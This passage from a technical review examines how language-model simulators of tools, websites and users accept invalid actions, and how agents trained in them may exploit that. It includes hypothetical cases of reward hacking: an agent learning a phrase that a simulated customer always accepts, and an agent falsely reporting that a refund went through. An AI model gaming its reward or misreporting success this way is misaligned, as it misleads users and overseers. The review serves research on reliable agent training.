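In a parallel case from robotics, Singh's audit found that one simulator was more accurate than the developers' released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but had more than twice the error at 368 steps. The parallel is imperfect because the network reads only the last 32 states, whereas a language model has the whole transcript and overlooks part of it.

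### Separating the causes

Of the four causes, only hidden rules have been tested in controlled experiments on language models that simulate software, and most of those experiments measured overall accuracy. The evidence for missing failures comes largely from robots, and the evidence for a tendency to agree comes from forecasts and simulated people.

An experiment could separate the causes by testing one model on the same calls under different conditions. Researchers would choose tools whose code they can run, then fine-tune two copies of the model on equal numbers of recorded calls. They would train one copy only on accepted calls and the other on both accepted and refused calls, making the refused calls by altering accepted ones in the same state, as Xu and colleagues did with robot actions. They would then test both copies and the original model on the same valid and invalid calls, with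 and without the tool's rules and data in the prompt, and report false acceptances and false failures separately.

If leniency comes from missing rules and data, showing them should reduce false acceptances in all three models. If it comes from a lack of failure examples, the copy given examples of refusals should do better even when both copies have the rules. Any leniency that remains with both the rules and the refusals included would suggest a bias in the model itself. To distinguish a bias toward good outcomes from a bias toward agreement, the test could include calls where refusal is the good outcome, such as a check that a shop declines a stolen card. To measure forgetting, it could place the event that makes a call invalid either one step or fifty steps before the call.

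The test would need many more invalid calls than existing benchmarks contain. EnvSimBench, for example, has 20. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-acceptance rates of 10% and 15% would require about 700 invalid calls per condition, or fewer if the conditions share the same calls.

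## Agents trained in simulators and tested outside them

A simulator can be lenient without doing much harm, because training may never reach the situations where it is lenient, or the agent may still learn mostly sound habits. The direct way to check whether leniency did harm is to train an agent in a simulator and test it outside that simulator. Several teams have done this, and their agents usually scored higher after training than before.

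An agent can score higher in tests outside the simulator even if the simulator was lenient. A simulated shop that accepts wrong order numbers can still teach an agent which tool issues refunds and how to fill in the request. To detect the leniency, researchers would need to compare success inside and outside the simulator throughout training and count the invalid calls that the simulator accepts. They would also need to run the outside tests on a working program, since a second simulator may accept the same mistakes.

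### Four training experiments

Li and colleagues had o4-mini simulate the environment and score each run 1 or 0 at the end. They started with 76 recorded runs of office tasks in programs such as Word, Excel and a calendar. GPT-5 and o4-mini then wrote 30,000 new runs modelled on these, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the new runs. They then trained it with 64 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks that need one application, and tested it in OfficeBench's real environment on tasks that need two or three.

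*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* uses the least real data. The researchers supplied only written descriptions of online tools, and Qwen3-8B wrote the tasks, simulated the customer and the tools, and judged the results. The agent trained for 200 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step, for a total of 25,600 simulated runs. The researchers then tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4.1 simulates the customer.

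Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, trained an agent to use websites. They fine-tuned GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on recorded browsing to predict how a page changes after a click or typing. The agent, which had already learned to browse from recorded runs, practised in simulated runs of at most five steps, each starting from a page in the recordings. A model judged whether it had completed the task. The researchers also replaced half of the simulated runs with successful recorded ones. They tested the agent on WebArena's 812 tasks and on live websites from the WebVoyager benchmark.

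In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team started from a small pool of recorded runs on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for general-purpose agents. The team varied the starting conditions and reworded the tasks to produce 4,000 simulated environments. Each task had a rubric that described the correct final state and determined the reward. The agent had up to 50 turns per task.

The table gives each agent's score before and after reinforcement learning in the simulator.

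| Study | Simulator | Reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | o4-mini | o4-mini | OfficeBench, two applications | 57.8% | 64.7% |
| Li and colleagues | o4-mini | o4-mini | OfficeBench, three applications | 27.3% | 34.5% |
| *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Function-calling leaderboard, multi-turn | 39.9% | 46.4% |
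| Ding and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-oss-120b | Model's own assessment | WebArena | 15.8% | 31.0% |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | Rubric for each task | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | Rubric for each task | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |

### Gains that leniency would not prevent

The largest gain in these papers is the least informative about leniency. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, a version of Qwen3-8B without assistant training improved from 8.4% to 83.9% on one set of single-turn tests, which check whether the agent picks the right function and fills in the right inputs. The agent never has to react to a refusal in these tests, so a simulator that accepted every call could have taught much of this skill, as long as the judge noticed badly formed calls. On multi-turn tasks, where the replies matter,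 the same agent improved only from 0% to 7.9%.

The version that already had assistant training improved only slightly. On τ²-bench it went from 24.0% to 26.0% on airline tasks, from 43.0% to 45.6% on retail and from 15.8% to 17.5% on telecom. These percentages are consistent with sets of 50, 114 and 114 tasks, so the total gain is six tasks out of 278. The paper's confidence intervals before and after training overlap almost completely in all three areas.

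The researchers argue that a simulator doesn't need to reproduce the real world. In their example, a simulated weather tool can give the wrong temperature for Seattle without much harm, as long as the agent picks a suitable tool, fills in its inputs correctly and uses the reply properly. The argument is convincing for the content of a successful reply, but it doesn't address whether the call should have succeeded. If an agent asks for the weather on 31 April and the simulator invents a forecast, the agent learns that it doesn't need to check dates.

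### Simulated practice against real practice

Li and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, training the same model with the same method in the real OfficeBench environment. That model scored 60.8% on two-application tasks and 28.6% on three-application tasks, lower than the simulator-trained model on both. But the scores are consistent with test sets of about 51 and 55 tasks, so the simulator-trained model solved roughly two more tasks in one set and three more in the other, which could easily be chance.

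The researchers offer a plausible reason why training in a simulator might work better than training in the real environment. The real environment returns short, fixed failure messages. The simulator's messages described the specific problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent then changed its plan and earned the reward. This is mild leniency, because the simulator correctly rejects the action but makes recovery easier than it will be in reality. The agent still improved in the real environment, so it evidently hadn't become dependent on long explanations.

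The office simulator also had the task's own test data in its prompt, along with an instruction to fail any action missing from a list of valid ones. The customer-service simulator had no such data and was free to make up results. Reinforcement learning with the customer-service simulator added between 1.0 and 3.1 points on τ²-bench, compared with about 7 in the office tasks. The two settings differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the data alone, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that missing facts cause errors.

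*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) also reports that agents trained only in a simulator did about as well on WebShop and ALFWorld as agents trained in the real programs. The simulator reasons step by step before it writes the next state and the reward, and it draws on a store of examples that starts with recorded real runs. The similar final scores don't show how many simulated successes were false. Both environments are ordinary programs, so replaying those successes in them would have shown this.

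### Better simulators and better agents

Simulator errors do weaken the trained agent. When Ding and colleagues replaced their fine-tuned simulator with the same model before fine-tuning, and kept everything else the same, the agent's score fell from 31.0% to 20.9% on WebArena and from 35.4% to 28.6% on live websites. The starting agent averaged 28.5% on the 13 live sites, so practice in the weaker simulator brought essentially no gain there, even with recorded expert runs mixed in.

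The Qwen Team found much the same in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as the simulator, the agent went from 65.4 to 66.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 47.8 on QwenClawBench. Nearly all of the improvement in the main experiment therefore depended on the specially trained simulator. The weaker simulator may have been more lenient, stricter, or less realistic.

The results also depend on which model writes the practice runs. In an appendix, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same agent on 15,000 runs written by either o4-mini or GPT-5. On τ²-bench, the agent trained on GPT-5's runs scored 30% on airline tasks and 40.2% on retail, while the one trained on o4-mini's scored 20% and 28.7%. On most of the other tests, the two agents had similar scores.

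A stronger model isn't always a better simulator. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, the researchers replaced the Qwen3-8B simulator with a compressed version of a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, and the agents improved in only two of nine comparisons. On the multi-turn tasks, the agent that started from the assistant-trained Qwen3-8B scored 41.3% after practising with the larger simulator and 46.4% after practising with the smaller one. The researchers suspect that compression made the larger simulator worse, but they didn't test this.

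The same paper shows that a higher quality rating for a simulation doesn't guarantee a better agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another language model, graded 100 simulated runs from 1 to 5. It rated tool simulation 3.77 with the usual tools and 4.82 with tools that keep a record of state. But the agent trained with the second set scored 1.0% on the multi-turn tasks, compared with 7.9% for the agent trained with the usual tools. The second set had far fewer tools, which may explain the difference. The judge also had no real tool to compare with, so a high rating may mean only that the replies looked right.

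### Simulated success during training

If an agent were exploiting its simulator, its reward there would keep rising while its real success stalled or fell. Li and colleagues report how real OfficeBench scores changed over the 64 training steps, but not how often o4-mini declared success. Ding and colleagues also report only real test scores. Neither paper counts the invalid actions its simulator accepted.

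*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* comes closest to tracking success both inside and outside the simulator. Its training tasks get harder when the average simulated reward in a batch exceeds 0.5 and easier when it drops below zero, so their difficulty is a rough record of simulated success. Difficulty rose smoothly and reached its maximum about halfway through training, while scores on the function-calling leaderboard also improved. This is evidence against a severe collapse, but it doesn't rule out moderate exploitation of the simulator, because difficulty could not rise any further after it reached the maximum and the training tasks differ from the test tasks.

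This paper also gives the only measurement of the judge's leniency. The researchers had Qwen3-8B judge 410 tool-use attempts for which a set of rules supplied the right answer. Of the attempts it passed, 72% were correct, and it passed 93% of all correct attempts. These figures and its overall accuracy of 87% imply that it passed about 45 of 287 wrong attempts, or 16%, and failed 7% of the correct ones. It was therefore more than twice as likely to pass a wrong attempt as to fail a correct one.

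Some of those lenient errors may have come from faults in the rules. The researchers checked 20 attempts that the rules had marked as wrong and found that ten were right. Even if the judge had passed all ten, about 35 false passes would remain, a rate of roughly 13%. The test measures only the judge's own errors, not those it inherits from training on the simulator's transcripts.

The judge's scoring rules could also discourage careful behaviour. The judge applies up to five criteria, adding them as the tasks get harder. The first is whether the agent fulfilled what the user wanted, and later ones penalise unnecessary calls and reward efficiency. If the simulated refund tool accepts any order number, looking up an order before refunding it never changes the outcome, and the judge may count the lookup as unnecessary. A careless agent that skips the lookup could then score higher. The judge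 may also mark down a correct refusal, because a customer whose refund window has closed wanted a refund and didn't get one.

The criterion against invented facts comes third, so at the start of training an agent can earn full reward while making things up. This early leniency did no obvious harm and may have helped. The assistant-trained Qwen3-8B scored 46.4% on multi-turn tasks when the criteria tightened gradually and 43.1% when all five applied from the beginning, a difference within the margin of error.

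### Details in prompts and data that favour success

The DynaWeb simulator's prompt includes the user's objective and describes each action as a step towards it. A simulator given the objective of finding a cheap blue kettle may write a results page that contains one. Ding and colleagues didn't test for this, though they could have done so by comparing the pages predicted with and without the objective. The simulator also predicts each page mainly from the current page and the latest action, so it can lose facts that the page doesn't show, such as what the agent put in the basket three pages earlier.

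The simulator's training data also contained few failures, because the researchers removed recordings with invalid actions before training. On a real website, clicking on some elements does nothing, and the agent's instructions warn about this. A simulator trained on few such examples may respond to every click as if it worked.

The Qwen Team filtered the recordings behind *Qwen-AgentWorld* in a similar way to remove noise. Agents often fall into a cycle of bad output, error and retry, and the team skipped those turns but kept the state that followed. The data may still contain many useful errors, but the filter removes some of the tool responses to badly formed requests, and a simulator needs to learn exactly how tools respond to these.

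Li and colleagues seem to have run into the consequences of unchecked actions and corrected for them by hand. The prompt that produced the 30,000 office runs, given in an appendix, lists a "critical error pattern" in which agents use a wrong folder or file name because they didn't look first. It requires every run to list the directory before any file operation, which teaches agents by example to check names before using them. This approach depends on developers already knowing how agents fail in the real environment, and it doesn't make the simulator reject a wrong file name during reinforcement learning.

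### Where practice in a simulator did harm

Ding and colleagues report that agents trained only on simulated runs tended to do worse on the web benchmarks than the agent they started from. Replacing about 40% of the simulated runs with real ones turned the loss into a substantial gain, and raising the share of real runs further added little. The loss would count as reward hacking in the strict sense if the simulated reward rose during training, but the paper doesn't report that reward. The researchers attribute the loss to invented content and errors that build up over a run, which could include lenient transitions, false failures and merely garbled pages.

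About 36% of actions in the test data led to an entirely new page, and GPT-5 judged 12% of the simulator's predictions for those actions to be completely wrong, which is about 4% of all steps. If the errors were independent, 20% of five-step runs and 73% of thirty-step runs would contain at least one completely wrong page. Agents did best when the simulated runs lasted four or five steps, which supports the theoretical recommendation to keep simulated runs short and start them from real states.

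A result from an independent test looks worse, but its cause is unclear. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* tested a Qwen3-8B agent that Li and colleagues had trained on simulated customer-service conversations and released.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | Released agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, single-turn (non-live) | 87.8% | 32.4% |
| Leaderboard, multi-turn | 39.9% | 2.0% |
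| τ²-bench, airline | 24.0% | 38.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 43.0% | 35.1% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 15.8% | 3.5% |

The agent improved on airline tasks, one of the two areas it had trained on, but lost most of its ability on general tool use. The loss has more likely explanations than leniency. The agent had first been heavily fine-tuned on airline and retail conversations, which can weaken other skills, and it may expect tool descriptions in a different format. Some other agents in the same comparison scored nearly zero until the researchers changed how they presented the tools. The two papers also report different retail scores for the starting model, 31.6% and 43.0%, so their test conditions must differ.

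### Learning one simulated user's habits

The clearest evidence of exploitation during training comes from LOGIGEN, a method for training agents. Its agents practised with one simulated user and learned that user's habits. Their scores with that user then diverged from their scores with a different simulated user.

Testing an agent with a user it wasn't trained with can expose exploitation, because a real gain in skill should carry over to the new user, while a trick that relies on the first user's habits should not. For example, a simulated customer might agree to anything that ends with "Shall I go ahead?". An agent could raise its training reward by learning to ask that question instead of finding out what the customer needs. A different simulated customer who answers "Go ahead with what?" would expose the trick. The comparison misses any weakness that both users share, which is a concern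 when both are language models that tend to be agreeable.

More varied replies during training make such a trick less successful. Suppose it succeeds in 90% of conversations with the agreeable customer but only 40% with the questioning one, while asking about the customer's needs succeeds in 70% with either. An agent that practises only with the agreeable customer will learn the trick. If the two customers appear equally often, the trick succeeds 65% of the time, so asking about needs becomes the better choice. Variety helps only if some of the replies make the trick fail, so adding customers with different names and moods makes no difference if they all say yes.

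LOGIGEN's evidence is about simulated people, not simulated tools. An agent could similarly exploit a simulated tool that accepts wrong order numbers, but its score would drop only in a test with a stricter tool. If the training and test simulators both lacked the list of orders, both would accept the wrong numbers and the scores would agree.

### Practising on failures

A simulator can also be deliberately harsher than reality. The Qwen Team tested this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* by giving the simulator written instructions to create difficulties such as occasional tool errors, results spread over several pages and batch jobs that fail halfway. One instruction describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. A large download must finish normally and then fail while unpacking, and a later check must show the disk as full.

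Practice with such instructions raised scores by 12.3 points on MCPMark, a test of tool use, and by 16.3 points on WideSearch, a test of web research. Simulated practice without the instructions produced far smaller gains. In search tasks, the agents scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents that had practised with a live search engine. So an agent can benefit from practising with errors more often than it would meet them in reality. The gains shrank when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting state, which again suggests that missing facts limit simulation.

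These results don't establish that leniency held the other agents back. The instructions changed several things at once, including how many steps a task took, and agents can learn more from a harder task even when the easier simulator makes no mistakes.

AgentRobustBench (2026) measured how well agents perform when their environment is disturbed. Across 21 models, disturbing the transitions (what happens after an action) lowered performance by roughly 30 points. Disturbing the rewards lowered it by roughly 40 points, and disturbing only the observations lowered it by fewer than 5. Training on randomised disturbances recovered some of the loss.

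A lenient simulator gives an agent little practice with transitions that go wrong, so we would expect an agent trained in one to show a large loss on the benchmark. But the benchmark tests only how agents behave when they meet unfamiliar errors. It doesn't compare agents trained in lenient simulators with agents trained in strict ones, and an agent trained entirely in real environments could be just as fragile if those environments seldom failed.

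## Whether pessimistic penalties catch confident false success

Researchers who train agents from recorded data have long dealt with simulator exploitation, and their standard method is a pessimistic penalty. It reduces the agent's reward wherever the simulator's estimated uncertainty is high, which steers the agent back towards situations that the simulator predicts well. The penalty works if uncertainty is high wherever the predictions are wrong, but a lenient simulator can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and the penalty would miss these.

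### MOPO: subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a simulator on recorded data and replace its reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the simulator is about action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the deduction.

The method rests on an exact formula for the simulator's error in scoring a policy. The error at each step of a simulated run is the simulated next state's value in the real environment minus the real next state's value there. The policy's simulated value minus its real value is the discounted sum of these errors over the run. If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the error at that step, the penalised score can't exceed the real value, so an agent that raises its penalised score raises a lower bound on its real performance.

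Yu and colleagues derive a guarantee for the trained policy that holds in comparison with every other policy π:

real value of the trained policy ≥ real value of π − 2λε(π)

where ε(π) is the total uncertainty that π is expected to collect over a simulated run. For example, suppose a careful refund agent really succeeds 80% of the time and collects a total uncertainty of 0.05. With λ = 1, training must then produce an agent that succeeds at least 70% of the time.

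The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the simulator's true error for every state and action. That error is the distance between the simulator's distribution of next states and the real one, which nobody can calculate without the real environment. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues trained several neural networks that each predicted an average and a spread, and used the largest spread as u. They write that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave λ for the user to tune.

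In 11 of 12 tests on simulated bodies that run, hop or walk, MOPO outscored the unpenalised algorithm by Janner and colleagues that it builds on. The exception was a test on hopping data that included recordings of an expert. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the agent scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while an agent that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9.

### MOReL: ending the run where models disagree

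Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, sort every combination of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if one can guarantee that the simulator's total variation distance from the real environment is at most α. An unknown combination sends the run to an added state called HALT, which it never leaves:

next state = HALT if (s, a) is unknown or s is HALT, otherwise the simulator's prediction

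reward = −κ if s is HALT, otherwise r(s, a)

Suppose κ equals the largest possible reward R, and simulated runs begin in the same states as real ones. A policy's value in this pessimistic simulator then exceeds its real value by at most 2γRh²α, where h is the effective horizon. With R = 1, h = 30 and α = 0.001, the bound is 1.74, and values can range from −30 to 30.

The practical version estimates the unknown region from disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks on the same data, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, and measured the largest difference between any two predictions:

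disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a chosen threshold, the run ends. Without the safeguard, real performance on several tasks dropped after a few hundred training steps. With it, performance rose steadily, and the simulated score never went far above the real one.

The two methods differ mainly in how strictly they treat uncertainty. MOPO lets an agent enter an uncertain area but reduces its reward there, whereas MOReL ends the run. Both approaches are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to train policies for real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain runs without MOReL's large negative reward. In a task that rewards only final success, ending a run with no reward is the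 same as marking it as failed, so the designer accepts some false failures to prevent false successes.

Neither guarantee automatically covers errors by the judge. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both methods assume the reward function is known, which isn't true when a language model is the judge. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, so that u also has to cover errors in the reward. The developer would then need to know how wrong the judge is.

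### Why a confident mistake keeps its reward

Suppose the agent can choose between two refund calls. The first uses a wrong order number, which the real tool always rejects but the simulator accepts in 95% of samples. The second uses the correct number, which the agent has looked up. It succeeds 70% of the time because the bank declines the rest, and the simulator reproduces this rate exactly.

Without a penalty, the invalid call scores 0.95 and the honest call 0.70. A natural penalty is one standard deviation of the simulated outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p. This is 0.22 for the invalid call and 0.46 for the honest one, so the penalised scores are 0.73 and 0.24. The penalty has increased the invalid call's lead from 0.25 to 0.49. Increasing the penalty weight λ widens the lead further, because the honest call always has the larger deduction.

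The penalty fails here because it breaks MOPO's condition that u be at least as large as the simulator's true error. For the invalid call, the simulator puts 95% of the probability on an outcome that never happens, so its true error is 0.95, but the standard deviation is less than a quarter of that. For the honest call, the true error is zero, so the penalty punishes the agent for a real risk. If u were the true error, a λ of 1 would give scores of 0 and 0.70, which are the real success rates.

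*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual penalty as a measure of disagreement among several models, which is meant to capture uncertainty from lack of data but not real randomness. The honest call therefore isn't penalized when five models all give it a 70% chance of success. But the penalty also misses a false success if all five models accept the wrong order number about 95% of the time. With acceptance rates of 94%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 96%, the standard deviation across models is below 0.01, and MOReL would class the call with the wrong number as known.

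Disagreement helps when at least one model has learned to reject the call. Suppose four models accept the wrong number 95% of the time and the fifth accepts it only 5% of the time. The average is 0.77, which would still beat the honest call. Subtracting the standard deviation across the models, 0.36, lowers the score to 0.41, so the honest call wins. With the other four models unchanged, the honest call wins whenever the fifth accepts the wrong number less than about 53% of the time.

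| How the score is calculated | Invalid call | Honest call |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Minus the spread of one simulator's outcomes | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Minus the disagreement of five models that share the habit | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Minus the disagreement when one of five rejects the call | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Minus the simulator's true error | 0 | 0.70 |
| Real success rate | 0 | 0.70 |

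### How often language models would share the habit

The five models could easily agree on the wrong answer. MOReL's networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data. For a simulated robot, this is often enough to make their predictions differ on movements unlike those they were trained on. But five copies of a language model trained on the same successful refunds would probably all confirm an order number with two digits swapped.

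Using models from different developers may not be enough either. Four models from four developers all rejected the valid wildlife-sightings call in EnvSimBench, so checking whether they agreed on the outcome would not have revealed the error. But the Qwen and Llama simulators in *From Word to World* erred in opposite directions on Claude's SciWorld runs, so a mixed set of models would probably catch some errors that copies of one model would miss.

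A simulator's confidence is still somewhat informative about whether it is right, as in *MLE-World*, so a penalty based on it should remove many errors. But training then favours the errors that remain. If a simulator is unsure about 19 kinds of invalid call and confident that a twentieth succeeds, the penalty discourages the first 19, but the agent can still learn to rely on the twentieth.

### Applying a penalty to text

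Robot simulators predict lists of numbers, and the distance between two lists is easy to measure. In text, "Refund confirmed" and "Your refund has gone through" mean the same thing in different words, while "confirmed" and "not confirmed" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A penalty on differences in wording would punish harmless variation and could miss differences in meaning.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write that pessimistic methods were designed for low-dimensional control and "do not extend to free-form text observations". They state this as background without testing it, and it seems too strong. A developer could sample several replies to each call, have a program or another model sort them into accepted and refused, and penalise disagreement between those labels. The penalty would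 then ignore differences in wording, but it would still miss a false success if five models all wrongly accepted the call.

No one seems to have published a test of a MOPO or MOReL penalty on a language model that simulates tools, web pages or games. The claim that such penalties miss confident false success therefore rests on the conditions of the theorems and a worked example, not on experiments. It is unknown how often real simulators are confidently lenient, or how often several of them are lenient about the same call.

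The closest experiment is in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent in two real text games, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. At each step, a language model predicted the results of several possible actions, and a second network, the critic, estimated the chance of success from each predicted result. These estimates gave the agent an extra training signal. The agent's success rate was 87.5% in ALFWorld and 52.9% in ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for standard reinforcement learning with a similar amount of real play.

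To account for unreliable predictions, the method weights each comparison between two actions by how often comparisons with a similar gap in value had been right in real runs. In a preliminary test where the critic saw the real results of the actions, it ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly, and 71% of the quarter with the largest gaps, so large gaps get more weight. In ScienceWorld, a predicted message that the task is complete receives the highest possible value, 1, without going through the critic. An invented completion would therefore usually create a large gap and could receive a high weight, unless earlier real runs had shown that large gaps were unreliable.

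The same experiment suggests that a penalty would mostly flag observations that reveal new objects. The language model exactly predicted only 26% of these, compared with 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen. Opening an unfamiliar cabinet would therefore look highly uncertain, although it is often what the agent should do.

### What a penalty does to error recovery

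Most records contain few errors, so several models may disagree about what follows an error even when their average prediction is right. Kidambi and colleagues note that a state can be classed as unknown even if the simulator is accurate there, because the classification depends on what one can guarantee.

Suppose the refund tool has just returned an error. The agent can look up the customer's orders and try again, which works 80% of the time. Or it can tell the customer that the refund has gone through, which is never true, though all five models give it a 60% chance of success. The models were trained on few recoveries, and they rate the lookup at 100%, 100%, 100%, 80% and 20%. The average of 0.80 is correct, but subtracting the standard deviation of 0.31 gives a penalised score of 0.49. The false claim keeps its score of 0.60 because the models agree on it. The penalty therefore reverses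 a ranking that was correct without it.

MOReL would go further and end the run at the lookup, so the agent would never practise the second attempt. The agent might also learn to avoid any call that could return an error. This would be a loss, since the Qwen Team's agents improved more when their simulator deliberately produced extra errors.

A penalty also can't correct false failures. If the simulator wrongly rejects a valid call, the call's score is already too low, and any deduction lowers it further. The MOPO guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the penalised score isn't too high.

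The obvious remedy is to record more errors and recoveries, so that the models' agreement about them is based on data. Kidambi and colleagues prove that when the records leave out situations the best policy would visit, there are environments in which every method that relies only on those records performs worse than that policy, however it handles uncertainty.

### Training the simulator against its worst case

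Another approach is to look for the simulator's errors directly and correct them. Dann and colleagues describe this as a game between two players:

minimise over simulators M̂ the maximum over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

The policy player searches for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value, and the simulator player tries to shrink that gap. The gap counts in both directions, so the policy player targets valid calls that the simulator wrongly rejects as much as invalid calls that it accepts. In the refund example, the invalid call has a gap of 0.95 and the honest call has none, so the policy player selects the invalid call however confident the simulator is.

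The paper turns the search for the worst policy into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. An agent acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the simulator's error. It learns to reach the transitions that the simulator gets wrong, and the simulator is then retrained on what the agent finds. Dann and colleagues prove that no policy's gap can exceed γL times the largest total error that any policy can collect this way. The constant L measures how quickly value can change between similar states. For software, L may have to be very large, since changing one digit can turn a refund into an error.

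A second theorem, for environments with discrete states, doesn't need L but requires the training data to cover what agents will do. Its bound is proportional to a constant κ (not MOReL's κ), which limits how many times more often a policy may visit any state-action pair than that pair appears in the data. If 5% of recorded calls are invalid and the trained agent makes invalid calls 40% of the time, κ is at least 8. If the records contain no invalid calls but the agent makes some, the theorem gives no guarantee.

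Dann and colleagues tested the method on simulated physical control tasks, such as balancing a pole and running. The first test, in five environments, started from data that under-represented difficult regions, such as the moment a foot hits the ground. In those regions, the method's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times lower than that of a simulator trained in the standard way. Part of that gain comes from extra data, because the standard simulator was trained only on the initial data while the new method kept collecting more. Average error rose in one environment, the pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076, as the simulator became less accurate in easy regions.

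The second test is more convincing, because both methods had a million steps in the real environment. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator, with no penalty. Policies from the new method's simulator came close to the best possible score in the real environment on all four tasks, while those from the standard simulator failed on three. But a shop that won't let an agent practise on live accounts can't offer a million real steps, and a developer who can run the software that often may as well train the agent on it directly.

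*Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works only from records of orders in three supply-chain datasets. Its simulator predicts delay risk, delivery time and whether an order arrives on time. A second component, the calibrator, gives more weight to the actions on which the simulator's errors are largest, and the simulator trains to reduce the weighted error. This is meant to make the simulator accurate where a small mistake would change which action looks best. But the formula rewards the calibrator only for finding large errors, and a large error doesn't always change how the actions rank.

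The paper also criticises pessimism for causing "policy collapse", in which an agent gives up risky but valuable actions along with the bad ones. Its method replaces the uncertainty penalty with a group of slightly altered versions of each state, and trains the policy towards actions that do better than the group's average. On a score that adds profit to on-time delivery, with a maximum of 2, the full method reached 1.123, 1.291 and 0.672 on the three datasets, compared with 1.103, 1.272 and 0.649 for the system it builds on. When the researchers added noise on the first dataset, the full method's score barely changed, while the older system's fell to 1.034.

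These gains are modest, and little of them can come from a more accurate simulator, since its overall accuracy on the first dataset was 93.52% against 93.51%. Calibration alone did reduce the loss of profit under noise on that dataset from 6.9% to 4.8%, but the noise consisted of random changes to the inputs or the simulator's internal state, which is a different problem from accepting an action that should fail. Each order also has only one recorded outcome, so scores for other choices presumably rest on a model's predictions. If that model were lenient in the same way as the simulator, the scores would not show it.

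The advantage of both methods over a penalty is that they don't depend on the simulator being unsure of its mistakes. But like audits with real runs, they need real outcomes for the actions in question. Sim2Act can only give weight to errors that appear in its records, so its calibrator can't find errors in how the simulator handles wrong order numbers if no recorded call used one.

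## Whether checks against real data and written rules catch false success

Dann and colleagues gave their method a million steps in the real environment to find a simulator's errors, and few developers could run that many. Checks that need less access to the real environment use a tool's written description, recorded runs or a few new calls to the tool. Those that need the least access miss the wrong order number in the refund example.

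### Rules that run before the simulator answers

Ordinary code can reject some invalid calls before a language model has a chance to accept them. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) simulates 65 invented apps that exist only as written specifications. For every call, a program first looks for unknown or missing inputs, wrong types, values outside the permitted range and malformed email addresses. If it finds one, it returns the error itself, so the call cannot succeed and the same bad call always gets the same message. The program still lets 48231 through, because it is a valid whole number.

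*SynthTools* adds a check in which a language model compares a call's inputs with one another and with background data about the task. The model returns an error code and a message for the first problem it finds, and only calls that pass get a simulated result.

The developers report that 97% of the simulator's responses to 698 test calls were correct, but most of the calls were valid. For 498 calls, the simulator only had to repeat the right answer from its background data. People checked the responses to the other 200, which included invalid calls, and found 94% correct. The developers also sent 161 calls to simulated versions of 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are working programs. The simulator matched the programs on 151 calls. Most of the ten mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool checks the login before or after the inputs. The paper doesn't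 separate false acceptances from false failures among the ten.

A much larger test covered all the tools, with a language model as judge.

| Type of call | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Breaks a rule of form, such as a wrong type | 95.9% |
| Breaks a rule about meaning, such as mismatched inputs | 83.6% |
| Valid | 82.5% |
| All calls | 86.2% |

Another table in the same appendix gives an overall accuracy of 94% instead of 86.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 86.2% is correct, missed violations make up about 1.4% of all responses instead of 0.6%, and wrong rejections 8% instead of 3.5%. The three accuracies can average 86.2% only if at least 28% of the calls were invalid, which puts the false-acceptance rate roughly between 1.4% and 5%. This rate includes only violations of the written description.

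The developers consider this balance favourable because a wrong rejection triggers a retry, while a false acceptance goes into the training data unnoticed. This reasoning holds only if a judge checks each response. Without a judge, the agent sees the false failure and may learn to avoid a call that works.

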